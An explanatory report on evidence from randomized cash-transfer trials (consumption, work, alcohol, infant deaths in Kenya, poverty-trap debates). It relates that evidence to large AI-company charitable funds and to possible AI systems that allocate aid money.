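# What Large-Scale Cash Transfer Research Implies for AI Systems Directing Resources at Global Problems

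## Cash transfers, randomized trials and AI systems that direct money

A cash transfer is money that a government or charity pays to a household, which decides how to spend it. More than 130 countries run such programs for poor families, according to *When Does Cash Affect Prices?*, a blog post from the Center for Global Development, a Washington research institute. The post describes extensive evidence that the payments reduce poverty, improve school attendance and, in many places, improve children's health.

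The effects of paying large sums to many people at once are a separate question. Over the past decade or so, economists have run experiments large enough to study it. In one of them, the charity GiveDirectly made large one-time payments to poor households across hundreds of villages in Kenya. AI is relevant to this research in two ways. Statistical models can help choose whom to pay, and the companies that build the most advanced models have become so valuable that the charitable funds attached to them now hold tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

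### Terms

A conditional cash transfer requires something of the family, such as keeping its children in school or taking them to a clinic for checkups. An unconditional cash transfer has no requirements, either for receiving the money or for spending it. GiveDirectly's payments in Kenya were unconditional, while the large government program in the Philippines discussed in the debate about prices is conditional. The difference matters little to local sellers, who receive the money either way, so researchers can learn something about local markets from both kinds of program.

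A $1,200 transfer can arrive as a lump sum or as a flow, such as $50 a month for two years. According to the Center for Global Development, this distinction is one reason why studies from different countries seem to conflict on prices. Kenyan recipients got a windfall, while Philippine families could count on a monthly payment for years, and the two groups responded very differently.

A recipient is a household that gets the money. A non-recipient lives in or near the same place and gets none, perhaps because its income was just above the cutoff or because it was not chosen in a lottery. Saturation is the share of households in a village or market area that receive the transfer. In the Philippine villages, the median was 65% and some reached 95%. The percentage that transfers add to a village's total income is saturation multiplied by the payment as a share of average household income. At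 the Philippine median, transfers added 15 to 20%, which implies that each payment was worth roughly a quarter of average household income there.

Sums of that size spread beyond the people who first receive them. A spillover is any effect of a transfer on people who did not get it. It can be good, as when a recipient hires a neighbor to build a wall, or bad, as when recipients buy so many eggs that the price rises for everyone else. The extent of bad spillovers depends partly on absorptive capacity, the amount of outside money that an economy or organization can use before extra money does much less good or causes harm. A village's capacity depends on how quickly its traders can bring in more goods. Countries have limits too, as do charities, which have only so many field officers.

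### Randomizing households and randomizing places

A randomized trial assigns people or places to treatment by chance. With enough of them, the treated and untreated groups start out alike on average, so researchers can attribute a later difference between the groups to the treatment. This inference also requires that the treatment not affect the untreated group.

In a hypothetical village, 100 households each consume $100 worth of goods a month (all figures are at constant prices). A charity pays 50 of them, chosen at random. A year later, each recipient household consumes $130 a month. The recipients have been buying from their neighbors and hiring them, so the other households now consume $110 each. Researchers who compare the two groups find a gap of $20 and report that the transfer raised consumption by $20. It actually raised the recipients' consumption by $30, but the comparison group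 also gained $10, so the estimate is $10 too low.

Now suppose the village's traders could not get more food and raised their prices instead, which lowered the non-recipients to $90. The recipients still reach $130, so the same comparison now gives $40.

Let *R* be the change in a recipient's consumption relative to a world with no program in the village, and *N* the same change for a non-recipient. A trial that randomizes households inside a village measures *R* − *N*. With saturation *s*, the average gain across the village is *sR* + (1 − *s*)*N*. In the village where neighbors gained, the trial measures $20 and the average gain is also $20. In the village where neighbors lost, the trial measures $40 but the average gain is $10. Researchers who looked only at the gap between recipients and non-recipients would conclude that the second program did twice as much good as the first, although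 its average gain was half as large.

To measure *R* and *N* separately, researchers need households that the money could not reach, so they randomize whole villages. Out of 100 villages, for example, they randomly choose 50 for the program, and nobody in the other 50 gets anything. Comparing recipients in the program villages with similar households in the other villages gives *R*. Comparing non-recipients in the program villages with similar households in the other villages gives *N*, which is negative if the program harms neighbors. If the program pays only families with thatched roofs, researchers must compare tin-roofed families in the program villages with tin-roofed families in the others. They can also randomly assign high saturation to some groups of villages and low saturation to others to see whether spillovers grow as more people get paid.

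Randomizing villages instead of households makes a trial's estimates less precise. A trial with 10,000 households in 100 villages then has only 100 draws instead of 10,000, because a drought or a new road affects all of a village's households together. A modest spillover can therefore go undetected. Villages also trade with one another, so if paid and unpaid villages use the same market town, some of the money and some of the price rises reach the comparison group. Randomizing districts reduces this problem but leaves even fewer units to compare.

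Even comparing whole districts cannot detect effects that the entire country shares. Paid and unpaid districts face the same exchange rate, so if a large inflow of foreign money pushes it up, it affects both groups and the comparison doesn't show it. A cash program could therefore do well in every village-level trial and still harm the country as a whole.

### Four roles for AI

Discussions of AI and cash transfers run together several jobs that are at very different stages.

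One use of AI in directing money is predicting who is poor. Governments of poor countries often have no income records for most of their people, and a full household survey is slow and expensive. A model trained on a smaller survey can estimate the living standards of everybody else from phone records, satellite images or a short questionnaire. Togo's government and GiveDirectly used such predictions to direct emergency payments during the COVID-19 pandemic. The model produces an estimate for each person or place, and people decide how to use it.

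An algorithm can also compute an optimal payment schedule. It takes the predictions, a budget and a goal, and returns an amount for each household. Someone has to choose the goal. Suppose there is $100 to spend, five people each fall $20 short of the poverty line, and a sixth falls $100 short. A program that aims to reduce the number of poor people would pay the five, while one that puts the greatest need first would pay the sixth. Such schedules exist as research, and a recent estimate of the cost of ending extreme poverty is based on one.

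AI is also creating new wealth for charity, even when no AI model decides where the money goes. Shares in AI companies have already become very valuable, and their owners have promised part of them to charity, so somebody will have to decide how to use the money.

The remaining role, deciding allocations, is one AI may take on in the future. An AI allocator is an AI system that recommends or decides who gets resources, how much and how fast. Prediction and scheduling tools already do part of the recommending, but a system that also made the decision and released the payment, with no person in between, would be new. Present uses in aid work look more like clerical and analytical help. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* describes the World Health Organization's Africa office using the company's Claude model to produce its Ebola situation report in under an hour, a task that used to take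 up to a day. In Burkina Faso, a team with the International Rescue Committee had Claude turn clinic registers into dashboards, which showed that over 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present. The team is now investigating why and deciding how to respond.

Besides adding judgment, that human step slows payments, which limits how much money can follow a bad ranking before somebody notices. Few people designed the delay as a safeguard, but an AI allocator with authority to pay would remove much of it. Most cash programs so far have had this delay, which is a reason for some care in applying their results to a system that pays faster.

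### The money at stake

On October 18, 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, announced a plan under which 5% of its shares would go to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The announcement mentions "direct distributions to specific populations" only as something the company might explore, alongside large donations to traditional nonprofits. It develops the example of workers whose jobs AI makes insecure.

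Anthropic went public a month later, and its stock exchange filing shows that it had put 846.8 million shares into the fund. These shares were worth about $82 billion at the close of the first day's trading, a Thursday. Two sessions later, at the close on Monday, November 23, they were worth about $74 billion, according to Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026). It is hard to promise people monthly payments from a budget that can lose $8 billion in two trading sessions.

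Anthropic has not announced any direct payments. The day after the plan appeared, Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, noted that the company had not specified whether the fund would pay affected workers. Four weeks later, eNCA's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) still found no details, and on November 23 Canelakes found no timetable for distributing money. More about the fund's governance is due in the coming months. Because the fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, it does not have to make the minimum yearly payout or file the public tax returns required of a nonprofit foundation. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, told eNCA that this leaves decisions with the company and makes transparency voluntary. Anthropic has said that it will report on the fund's activities. Wolfolds called the research on cash transfers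 encouraging and thought the harder problem might be identifying who has been affected by AI. This targeting problem is probably harder than finding the poor, because a lost job rarely has a single cause.

A separate $200 million commitment pays for research. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) lists income support for people displaced by AI as one of five priorities, but the money is for studying such support, not providing it.

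The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the maker of ChatGPT, is larger. Its holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing obtained by *The New York Times* and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). About $140.2 billion of this was equity in the company, and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares. The $130 billion figure still circulating this autumn dates from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at the end of the year, though it began the year with only $14 million on hand.

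The OpenAI Foundation's giving has since sped up. In March 2026 it set a goal of investing at least $1 billion over the following year, and by early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元*, a Chinese news item. OpenAI said the money would go to life sciences and curing diseases, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience and community programs, and it includes the first part of a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience.

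Some of this will reach poor people in poor countries as services. OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026) announced $60 million for six organizations that aim to help deliver weather and crop disease forecasts to 100 million farmers in Asia and East Africa over three years. The funding comes to 60 cents per farmer. A forecast may well be worth far more than that to someone deciding when to sow, but it doesn't give villagers money to spend. Neither company has committed its fund to cash for the global poor.

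Two further pools come from Anthropic's staff and founders. The table sets them beside the funds, with the Anthropic figures from Canelakes.

| Pool | Reported value | Status | When money can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $74 billion (November 23, 2026) | Shares already in the fund, under company control | No timetable |
| Anthropic employees' pledges plus the company's match | About $76 billion at $95 a share | Pledges through the company's donation program | For most holders, after a lockup of up to 180 days |
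| Anthropic cofounders' pledges | $112 billion at the offering price of $83 | "Voluntary, revocable" and not legally binding | After a lockup of up to 365 days, with part eligible sooner |
| OpenAI Foundation | About $167 billion (end of 2025) | Held by the nonprofit | Grants under way |

These are values of shares, and someone usually has to sell the shares before anyone can spend the money. Elon Musk criticized Anthropic's plan and recommended giving shares straight to the public, without selling them first. He pledged one SpaceX share to every American child, a gift worth about $10.5 billion according to eNCA. This would be a huge direct distribution in one of the richest countries in the world.

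Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the valuations of leading US AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) calls the figure napkin math. Part of the money could go to poor households through existing channels. Coefficient Giving, a funder whose founders invested early in Anthropic, raised its commitment to the grantmaker GiveWell to $1 billion in July. But intending to give is easy, and Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches funders with scientific projects, told AsiaOne that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard."

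An AI allocator might make it much easier. One given $1 billion and told to pay it out in lump sums of $1,000 within six months would have to find and pay a million households, about 5,500 a day. At 50 households to a village, the money would reach 20,000 villages. With $37 billion, it would reach 740,000. If a system could move billions within months, how would the money affect the households that receive it, their neighbors, the markets where they all shop, the national currency, and the organizations that have to deliver it?

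## What poor households do with the money

In poor countries, households that receive cash eat more, own more and, on average, work no less. The broadest evidence comes from *Unconditional Cash Transfers* (Crosta, Karlan and colleagues, 2024), which combined 115 studies of 72 programs in 34 low- and middle-income countries. All the studies were randomized trials, and most measured effects between one and four years after the first payment. Ten of the 13 outcomes clearly improved. The estimates for hours worked, children's weight and stunting (being far too short for one's age) were also favorable, but too uncertain to rule out no effect.

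The programs paid very different sums, so the researchers divided each effect by the amount paid. They converted all sums to purchasing-power dollars because a dollar buys more in a poor country. The median program had paid $409 by the time of the survey.

| Outcome | Effect per $100 paid (95% interval) | Effect at the median, $409 | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly household consumption | $3.30 ($2.50 to $4.10) | $13.30 | 45 |
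| Monthly food consumption | $2.20 ($1.60 to $2.90) | $9.10 | 31 |
| Monthly income | $1.40 ($1.00 to $1.90) | $5.90 | 38 |
| Total assets | $19.60 ($12.60 to $26.80) | $79.90 | 28 |
| Labor force participation | 0.8 points (0.4 to 1.3) | 3.4 points | 11 |
| Hours worked per week | 0.1 (−0.1 to 0.2) | 0.3 | 13 |
| School enrollment | 0.9 points (0.4 to 1.4) | 3.8 points | 16 |
| Food security | 0.03 SD (0.02 to 0.04) | 0.1 SD | 25 |
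| Psychological well-being | 0.04 SD (0.02 to 0.05) | 0.1 SD | 30 |
| Children's height for age | 0.01 SD (0.002 to 0.014) | 0.03 SD | 18 |

About two-thirds of the households' extra consumption is food. School enrollment rises by nearly 4 percentage points at the median, although the payments are unconditional. The improvements in food security and well-being are modest. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations (SD) moves a household from the middle of the ranking to about the 54th percentile. The SD measures how widely scores vary among households that received no payments.

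Recipients behave differently when they expect more payments. While monthly payments continue, each $100 a month raises monthly consumption by about $84, and researchers found no detectable growth in total assets. After a lump sum, each $100 raises household assets by about $22 and monthly consumption by about $2.50. The extra consumption adds up to $30 a year, a 30% annual return for as long as it lasts.

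### Combining programs that differ

Crosta and colleagues did not assume that cash has the same true effect everywhere. Their model has two layers. Study *n* reports an estimate *Tₙ*, which differs from the program's true effect *θₙ* because of sampling error, with standard error *sₙ*. The true effects also vary from program to program, around a mean *μ* with standard deviation *σ*. The model estimates *μ* and *σ* from all the studies together. If both are known, the best estimate for a single program is a weighted average of its own result and the mean:

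*θₙ* ≈ *w* × *Tₙ* + (1 − *w*) × *μ*, where *w* = *σ*² / (*σ*² + *sₙ*²)

Suppose the mean effect is $3 of monthly consumption per $100, *σ* is also $3, and a new study reports $8. If the study is small, with a standard error of $3, *w* is one half and the estimate falls to $5.50. If it is large, with a standard error of $1, *w* is 0.9 and the estimate falls only to $7.50. The researchers also let the mean differ between types of program, such as lump sums and continuing payments.

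Anyone planning a new program needs to know how much effects vary between programs, as well as the average effect. The interval of $2.50 to $4.10 for consumption is for the average across programs, and a single program's effect can fall well outside it. In the made-up example, about one program in six would have a true effect below zero.

The researchers measure how much the programs have in common with a pooling factor between 0 and 1. It is 0.54 for consumption and 0.16 for psychological well-being, so the average predicts a new program's effect on consumption much better than its effect on psychological well-being. A few programs had unusually large effects, and when the researchers allowed for this, the median effect was typically about 20% below the mean. An AI allocator that forecast the mean effect for every new place would usually be too optimistic.

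### An early trial in Kenya

Between 2011 and 2013, GiveDirectly sent money to randomly chosen poor households in rural Kenya through M-Pesa, a mobile money system. J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials, reports a sample of 1,440 households in 120 villages in its summary, *Improving Economic and Psychological Well-being through Unconditional Cash Transfer in Kenya*. Haushofer and Shapiro's *The short-term impact of unconditional cash transfers to the poor* describes a lottery among villages and another among households.

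Further lotteries among the recipients decided whether the wife or the husband received the money, whether it came all at once or in monthly installments over nine months, and whether it was worth $404 or $1,525, adjusted for purchasing power. GiveDirectly told recipients not to expect more.

Without the program, a household consumed about $158 a month. The small transfer was worth about two and a half months of consumption and the large one nearly ten. Haushofer and Shapiro found that monthly consumption rose to more than $190, a gain of over a fifth. The follow-up interviews took place between one and 14 months after the program ended, so some households had only just received their last payment. The gain therefore includes spending from the transfer itself as well as from income earned on whatever people had bought with it.

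Deciding by lottery whether the wife or the husband gets the money is a better way to test whether the recipient's sex matters than comparing different programs. In the pooled data, programs that paid women raised monthly consumption by $4.60 per $100, against $2.50 for programs that did not choose recipients by sex. The form of payment could explain part of the gap, because about two-thirds of the programs for women paid in installments, while most of the others paid lump sums.

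### Alcohol and tobacco

Officials in many countries have worried that recipients, particularly men, will spend the money on alcohol. *Cash Transfers and Temptation Goods* (Evans and Popova, 2014) collects 44 estimates of the effect of transfers on alcohol and tobacco, from 19 studies in ten countries. The studies cover both conditional and unconditional programs, and some did not use random assignment.

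Of the 44 estimates, 12 showed a statistically significant fall in spending, and another 24 showed no change or a fall that could be due to chance. Six showed an increase that could be due to chance. Only two showed a significant increase, and neither came from a randomized trial. In Indonesia, spending fell after the first payment and rose slightly after the second. The Peru study found more spending on alcohol with one statistical method and less with another.

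This is a little surprising, because poor people normally spend more on alcohol and tobacco as they get richer. Evans and Popova cite data on 21 urban or rural populations that compare households living on less than $1.08 a day with those living on less than $2.16. In 14 of them, the better-off group spent at least as large a share of its budget on these goods. Transfers may differ from ordinary income because they come with advice. Recipients in Zimbabwe, for example, were told not to waste the money on drinks. Many programs also pay women, who may be less likely to buy alcohol and tobacco. Some people may also want to cut down. In a survey in Hyderabad, India, 28% of households named an expense they would like to eliminate, most often alcohol and tobacco.

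Counting positive and negative estimates gives a small, noisy study as much weight as a large one, and 30 of the 44 estimates are not statistically significant, so the count could miss modest increases. But only eight of the 44 estimates are positive, far fewer than we would expect if transfers usually led people to drink and smoke more. GiveWell, which has reviewed GiveDirectly's program in detail, sees no credible evidence that the program raises this kind of spending.

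### Work

Cash transfers are very unlikely to cause a large average drop in work, which is the other common fear about them. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues reviewed seven programs in 2017, six of them conditional. Crosta and colleagues summarize that review's results on work as mostly positive and at worst null, and they found similar results in their own larger collection of studies. At the median transfer, labor force participation rises by 3.4 percentage points and weekly hours rise by about 20 minutes, with an interval for hours that runs from a fall of 20 minutes to a rise of almost an hour.

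The evidence that cash *increases* work is weaker. There are only 17 estimates of the effect on participation, and two very large ones from a single program in Nigeria raise the average.

Cash transfers change the kind of work people do more clearly than the amount. For every $100 a month in transfers, the share of people in wage jobs falls by 12 percentage points and the share working for themselves rises by 15, mostly outside farming. For example, somebody who used to weed other people's fields can now buy stock for a stall. But these are averages over all adults, and at least one group of recipients in Kenya cut their hours sharply.

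### Infant deaths in Kenya

Infant deaths are rare, so a trial needs thousands of births to detect a change. Walker, Shankar and colleagues collected data on that many for *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (2025) by returning to 653 villages in western Kenya, where GiveDirectly had paid over 10,500 households, mostly in 2015 and 2016. A lottery chose which villages got the program, and every household with a thatched roof in those villages received $1,000, about three-quarters of its yearly spending, in three installments over eight months. A second lottery determined whether the program reached two-thirds or one-third of the villages in each cluster of about ten.

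In 2023, interviewers asked women in these villages about their births and any children who had died. They recorded over 100,000 births, about 6,300 of them to eligible households during the program years, 2015 to 2017.

In low-saturation clusters, 40.2 of every 1,000 babies in eligible households died before their first birthday in villages that received no transfers. The program reduced infant deaths by 19.5 per 1,000, or 48%, among recipients in high-saturation clusters (standard error 6.9). The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 6 to 33 fewer deaths per 1,000, a reduction of 15% to 82%. Deaths before age five fell by 45%, from 57.4 per 1,000.

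These figures include the effect of money paid in nearby villages, to which the researchers attribute about 11.5 of the 19.5 deaths avoided. They attribute the other 8 to money paid in the family's own village, though neither number is precise. A program that paid a few scattered households might save far fewer babies.

The effect on infant deaths depended heavily on when the money arrived. Among babies born while their households were receiving payments, there were 39.7 fewer deaths per 1,000, and almost none died. Payments made before the pregnancy had essentially no effect, and the gap in infant deaths between paid and unpaid villages disappeared once the program ended.

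Walker and colleagues can largely rule out the possibility that infant deaths fell because the money changed who had children, even though about 10% more women gave birth during the program. The biggest drop in deaths was among babies born in the first nine months after payments began, and their mothers were already pregnant when they learned that they would be paid.

The money raised the share of births in hospitals by 20 percentage points, from 44%. The increase came mainly from the half of households that lived closer to a hospital. In the other half, who were more than 50 minutes away on average, hospital births did not clearly increase, yet there were 20 fewer deaths per 1,000. Better access to a hospital may have helped, but it cannot explain the whole fall in deaths.

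Rest is the other likely reason child deaths fell. Women in the control villages did nearly 40 hours of productive work a week, often heavy physical labor, in the last three months of pregnancy and the first three after birth. Among recipients, women in the same period worked 24 fewer hours a week, while men and other women did not cut back. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and it rests on a much smaller sample than the death figures. But it fits the causes of death, which they inferred from interviews with families about each child's symptoms. Deaths from birth complications and other newborn problems fell by 75%, more than deaths from any other cause. Women with infants also reported 66% fewer major health problems.

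GiveWell's *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers*, a 2024 blog post, halved a preliminary estimate of the effect on under-five deaths. Outside researchers had not yet examined the estimate, and GiveWell did not clearly understand how cash could have such an effect. The estimate also implied that children in recipient households were a third less likely to die than the average Kenyan child, although their families were still poorer. The evidence on rest and hospital births has since partly explained how cash could have this effect. The comparison with the average Kenyan child is also a weaker objection than it seems, because recipients were much better off than usual in the months that mattered. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024), updated in October 2025, keeps the cut, which is cautious but reasonable because halving the fall in infant deaths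 to 24% still leaves it inside the confidence interval.

Even if the mortality estimates are taken at face value, untargeted cash is an expensive way to save lives. GiveWell put the cost at about $100,000 per child saved, compared with $3,000 to $5,500 for the health charities it recommends. Walker and colleagues estimate that paying only women in the last three months of pregnancy would lower that to about $39,000. GiveDirectly is now piloting payments to pregnant women in rural Kenya, though it accepts that its programs will always cost more per life saved than the leading health programs. Unlike malaria pills, cash also lets households buy food, roofs and livestock.

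Walker and colleagues compared infant deaths across households grouped by earlier machine-learning predictions of how much their consumption would rise. Deaths fell mainly in the households with the smallest predicted gains, and hardly at all in those with the largest. The analysis was exploratory and used a smaller sample, but the pattern makes sense because a mother who rests instead of working earns less. An AI system told to maximize consumption could therefore have directed money away from the families where it would have prevented infant deaths.

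### Other evidence on deaths

A randomized trial in Rwanda also suggested a 70% fall in child deaths, but only 13 children died in the unpaid group and two in the paid group. The result is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

Walker and colleagues checked their result against comparisons between countries, which cover far more people. In 2014, a country with 1% higher income per person had, on average, about 0.79% lower infant mortality. Compounded over a 75% rise in income, the size of the Kenyan transfer relative to yearly spending, this predicts a fall in infant deaths of about 36%, not far from the 48% in the trial. But richer countries also have better hospitals and cleaner water, so the match is only suggestive.

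The evidence is weaker for adults. In a 2023 article in *Nature*, Aaron Richterman and colleagues found a link between cash programs and lower mortality among adults and children in low- and middle-income countries. But governments don't start cash programs at random. A government that begins paying poor families may also be building clinics, and the effects of the two are hard to separate. The Kenyan study counted only children's deaths, and the program did not clearly improve the self-reported health of adults in general.

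### Can researchers trust the answers?

Most of these results come from interviews with people who knew whether they had received money. Recipients may exaggerate how well they are doing because they are grateful, or play it down in the hope of another payment.

Asking people what they bought with a transfer is a poor way to learn how it changed their spending. Someone who spends the transfer on school fees, then spends the money they had saved for fees on cigarettes, can truthfully say that the transfer went to school fees. Trials avoid this problem by comparing the total spending of households that did and did not receive transfers, but they still depend on honest answers. Suppose a household without a transfer spends $4 a month on alcohol and a household with one spends $5. If both report half of their spending, the survey records $2.00 and $2.50, and the increase is still visible. If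 the household with the transfer reports only a third, because program staff told it not to waste the money, the survey records $1.67 and the increase looks like a fall. This weakens the evidence on alcohol and tobacco, because advice that might persuade people to drink less might also persuade them to hide their drinking.

Psychological well-being is probably the outcome most exposed to reporting bias, since only respondents know how they feel. The gains are concentrated in programs that were still paying at the time of the survey, while the average effect of lump sums is close to zero. A steady income may make people feel better, or they may just be polite to somebody who is still sending them money. *Cash transfers* (McGuire, Kaiser and Bach-Mortensen, 2020) also pooled studies of well-being and mental health, and found improvements that Crosta and colleagues describe as modest. Both reviews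 rely on self-reports, so their agreement doesn't settle whether the gains are real.

Reported consumption is somewhat harder to distort, because a household would have to slant its answers about many separate purchases. Its accuracy matters because GiveWell attributes about half of the benefits of GiveDirectly's main program to recipients' higher consumption.

The most reliable findings concern outcomes that an interviewer can measure or see, such as a child's height or a new roof, and events that families do not forget, such as an infant's death. The Kenyan figures on infant deaths still depend on what relatives remembered six to eight years later, and Walker and colleagues checked them in several ways. Nearly the same share of households answered in paid and unpaid villages. The two groups reported similar infant mortality for 2011 to 2014, before the program, and the money had no apparent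 effect on infant deaths where it came after a child's first birthday. Misreporting could explain these results only if paid families hid the deaths of babies born around the time of the payments but reported the deaths of those born a few years earlier.

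## How the benefit changes with transfer size, income and time

An extra $1,000 is worth more to someone with little money than to someone with plenty. Economists often express this with a welfare function, a formula that turns a person's yearly consumption *c* into a number for how well off that person is:

*u*(*c*) = *c*^(1 − *ρ*) / (1 − *ρ*)

The parameter *ρ* (rho) sets how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. One more dollar adds 1/*c*^*ρ* to the utility of someone who consumes *c*, so at *ρ* = 0 a dollar counts the same for everyone. At *ρ* = 1 the utility formula would divide by zero, so economists use the natural logarithm, ln *c*, instead. With logarithmic utility, a person who consumes 50 times as much as another gets one-fiftieth of the benefit from the next dollar.

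For someone who consumes $700 a year, an extra $1,000 raises log utility by ln(1,700/700), or about 0.89. For someone who consumes $35,000, it adds ln(36,000/35,000), or about 0.03. Splitting the $1,000 equally between two people who each consume $700 raises their combined log utility by 2 × ln(1,200/700), or about 1.08, because the first $500 is worth more to each of them than a second $500 would be. A higher *ρ* strengthens the case both for paying the poor and for splitting the money.

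| *ρ* | Benefit of $1,000 at $700 a year, relative to $35,000 a year | Gain from splitting $1,000 between two people at $700 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same | None |
| 1 | About 31 times as large | 21% |
| 2 | About 1,060 times as large | 42% |

An allocator cannot determine which *ρ* to use from trials alone, because the choice depends partly on how much priority the poor should get, which is a moral question.

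The formula counts only consumption, so it leaves out a child's survival or a mother's rest unless somebody adds them. It also treats a disabled person with high medical costs as being as well off as a healthy person who consumes the same amount, and it omits effects on neighbors and the cost of delivery. The example assumes that people spend the whole transfer within a year. Without that assumption, splitting can be the worse choice.

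Suppose $1,000 buys a cow that adds $200 a year to its owner's consumption for ten years. If the owner previously consumed $700 a year, the gain in log utility is 0.25 a year, or 2.5 over the decade. If $500 bought half as much livestock and yielded half the income, two people with $500 each would gain 2.7 between them, so splitting the $1,000 would still do more good. But if nothing smaller than a cow is worth keeping, both might spend the money instead, for a one-time gain of 1.08 between them. The best transfer size therefore depends on what people can do with different amounts of money, which trials can measure.

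### Do larger transfers do more per dollar?

*Intervention Size and Persistence* (Kondylis and Loeser, 2021) pools 38 estimates from 17 randomized trials in 14 developing countries. Only 18 of the estimates, from seven trials, are for cash alone. The rest come from graduation programs, which add training and coaching to cash or a productive asset such as livestock.

Each dollar of plain cash raised yearly consumption by about 35 cents after the payments had ended. Doubling the transfer lowered that gain by about 10 cents. If $1,000 raises a household's consumption by $350 a year, $2,000 raises it by only about $490, while two households given $1,000 each would gain $700 in total. Larger transfers are somewhat cheaper to deliver per dollar, since finding and enrolling a household costs about the same whatever it receives. Doubling the transfer saved about 5 cents per dollar, but smaller transfers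 still raised consumption more per dollar spent after Kondylis and Loeser accounted for delivery costs.

The effect of all transfers together faded slowly, by about 8% of its average size a year, and the effects of larger transfers did not fade more slowly than those of small ones. In theory they should have, because a hungry household spends most of a small payment at once but can save or invest a bigger share of a large one.

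One reason may be that households run out of good investments. A second sewing machine, for example, earns less than the first. Aggarwal, Aker and colleagues (2024) found in *The Dynamic Effects of Cash Transfers to Agricultural Households* that harvests in Liberia and Malawi increased by similar amounts whatever the size of the transfer, while people who got more spent more on housing and durable goods. A better house benefits the people living in it but doesn't produce much income.

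Seven trials is a small sample, and only four of the 18 cash estimates come from more than two and a half years after the last payment. In Crosta and colleagues' larger pool of trials, effects were closer to proportional to grant size. Neither analysis found that large transfers do more per dollar. But both mostly compare averages between programs, which could hide a threshold that matters for some households.

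### The case for a big push

In a poverty trap, being poor keeps people poor. In the version most relevant to transfers, the only good investments are large and indivisible, and poor people cannot borrow to make them. A household with assets below some threshold slides back to where it began, while one above it keeps getting richer. If such thresholds are common, a program that gives small amounts to many households could leave all of them below the threshold.

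The best-known evidence comes from Bangladesh, where in 2007 the development organization BRAC began offering very poor women a choice of assets worth about $490, adjusted for purchasing power. Nine in ten chose a cow. The women also received training and temporary support. *Why Do People Stay Poor?* (Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues, 2022) tracks 6,000 poor households over 11 years, about half of them in villages chosen by lottery for the program.

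Balboni and colleagues compared each recipient household's assets just after the transfer with its assets four years later, and found a threshold at $504, slightly more than the price of a cow. Households that the transfer left below the threshold lost 14% of their assets on average over those four years, and those it lifted above gained 16%. The gap was still there after 11 years. Most households below the threshold had owned nothing before the program and missed it by about $16, roughly the price of a cart or a cowshed. Balboni and colleagues suggest that a cow doesn't pay without such things, because its owner can't get milk to market or keep the animal healthy.

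This finding is now in dispute. BRAC gave everyone about the same asset, so the comparison depends on what households already had and on local cow prices, neither of which was randomized. Karlan, Raswan and Udry (2026), in *The Sisyphean Pursuit of Evidence for Poverty Traps*, found that cow prices largely determined which households counted as above the threshold. Of the 1,549 recipient households that had reported no assets, 769 counted as above it and 780 as below it, solely because cow prices differed between areas. Areas with expensive cows also had better electricity access and less river erosion, so households' assets there may have grown for other reasons. When Karlan and colleagues analyzed the expensive and cheap areas separately, the steep part of the curve disappeared. They also found no convincing threshold in seven similar programs in Asia, Africa and Latin America.

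The shape of the curve also depends on how assets are scaled. The original study used logarithms to measure growth in percentage terms. Because zero has no logarithm and 8% of households reported zero assets after four years, the study added a constant to every household's assets. With several other constants, or with plain money values, the curve never crosses the line from below. In plain money, assets grew on average at every starting level.

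In a 2026 reply, also titled *Why do people stay poor?*, Balboni and colleagues accept that the curve alone can't identify a trap when households differ. Averaging over more and less talented people can create the appearance of a trap where none exists, or hide a real one. They base their case on the long-run divergence, combined with the comparison to villages that had no program, and on tests of whether households with more assets are less likely to see those assets shrink. The tests show a jump in both the expensive and the cheap areas when households are grouped into tenths by assets, but Karlan and colleagues found that the jump is no longer statistically significant with other groupings. Balboni and colleagues also concede that they can't tell which households were trapped.

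Even if the Bangladeshi threshold is real, crossing it did not make anyone rich. In the World Bank's *The dangers of taking theory too literally*, the economist David McKenzie notes that households moved toward one of two asset levels, about $410 or $800. He suspects that a lack of schooling and living in a remote village did more to keep these women poor than not having a cow.

Assigning transfer sizes at random avoids most of these problems. *How Big Does a “Big Push” Need to Be?* (Assaad, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that did this with 3,469 poor households in southern Egypt. Some received assets worth 11,000 Egyptian pounds, about $700, with training, coaching and temporary cash. Others received assets worth half as much and about half the amount of most other support. A third group received nothing.

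| After 40 months, gain over the unpaid group | Full transfer | Half transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets (Egyptian pounds) | 13,161 | 8,156 |
| Monthly household consumption (Egyptian pounds) | 240 | 276 |

Two half transfers would have added about 16,300 pounds of assets, compared with 13,161 for one full transfer. Assaad and colleagues found no sign of a poverty trap at any level of initial wealth they examined. The lottery showed that giving a household more did not make its assets grow faster. When they instead compared households that started with different assets, as research in Bangladesh had done, the results misleadingly suggested a threshold, because the assets of households that already owned more grew faster.

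The test in Egypt could not have detected a threshold at larger sums, such as the price of a cow. A cow there cost about five times the half transfer, so nobody could buy one. IFPRI's *Can simpler cheaper poverty graduation programs still deliver* (2026) describes a cheaper program in rural Ethiopia that modestly raised savings and livestock income but produced no lasting gain in consumption or food security. The institute suggests that smaller transfers and lighter support may be too little for extremely poor households in places prone to shocks such as drought.

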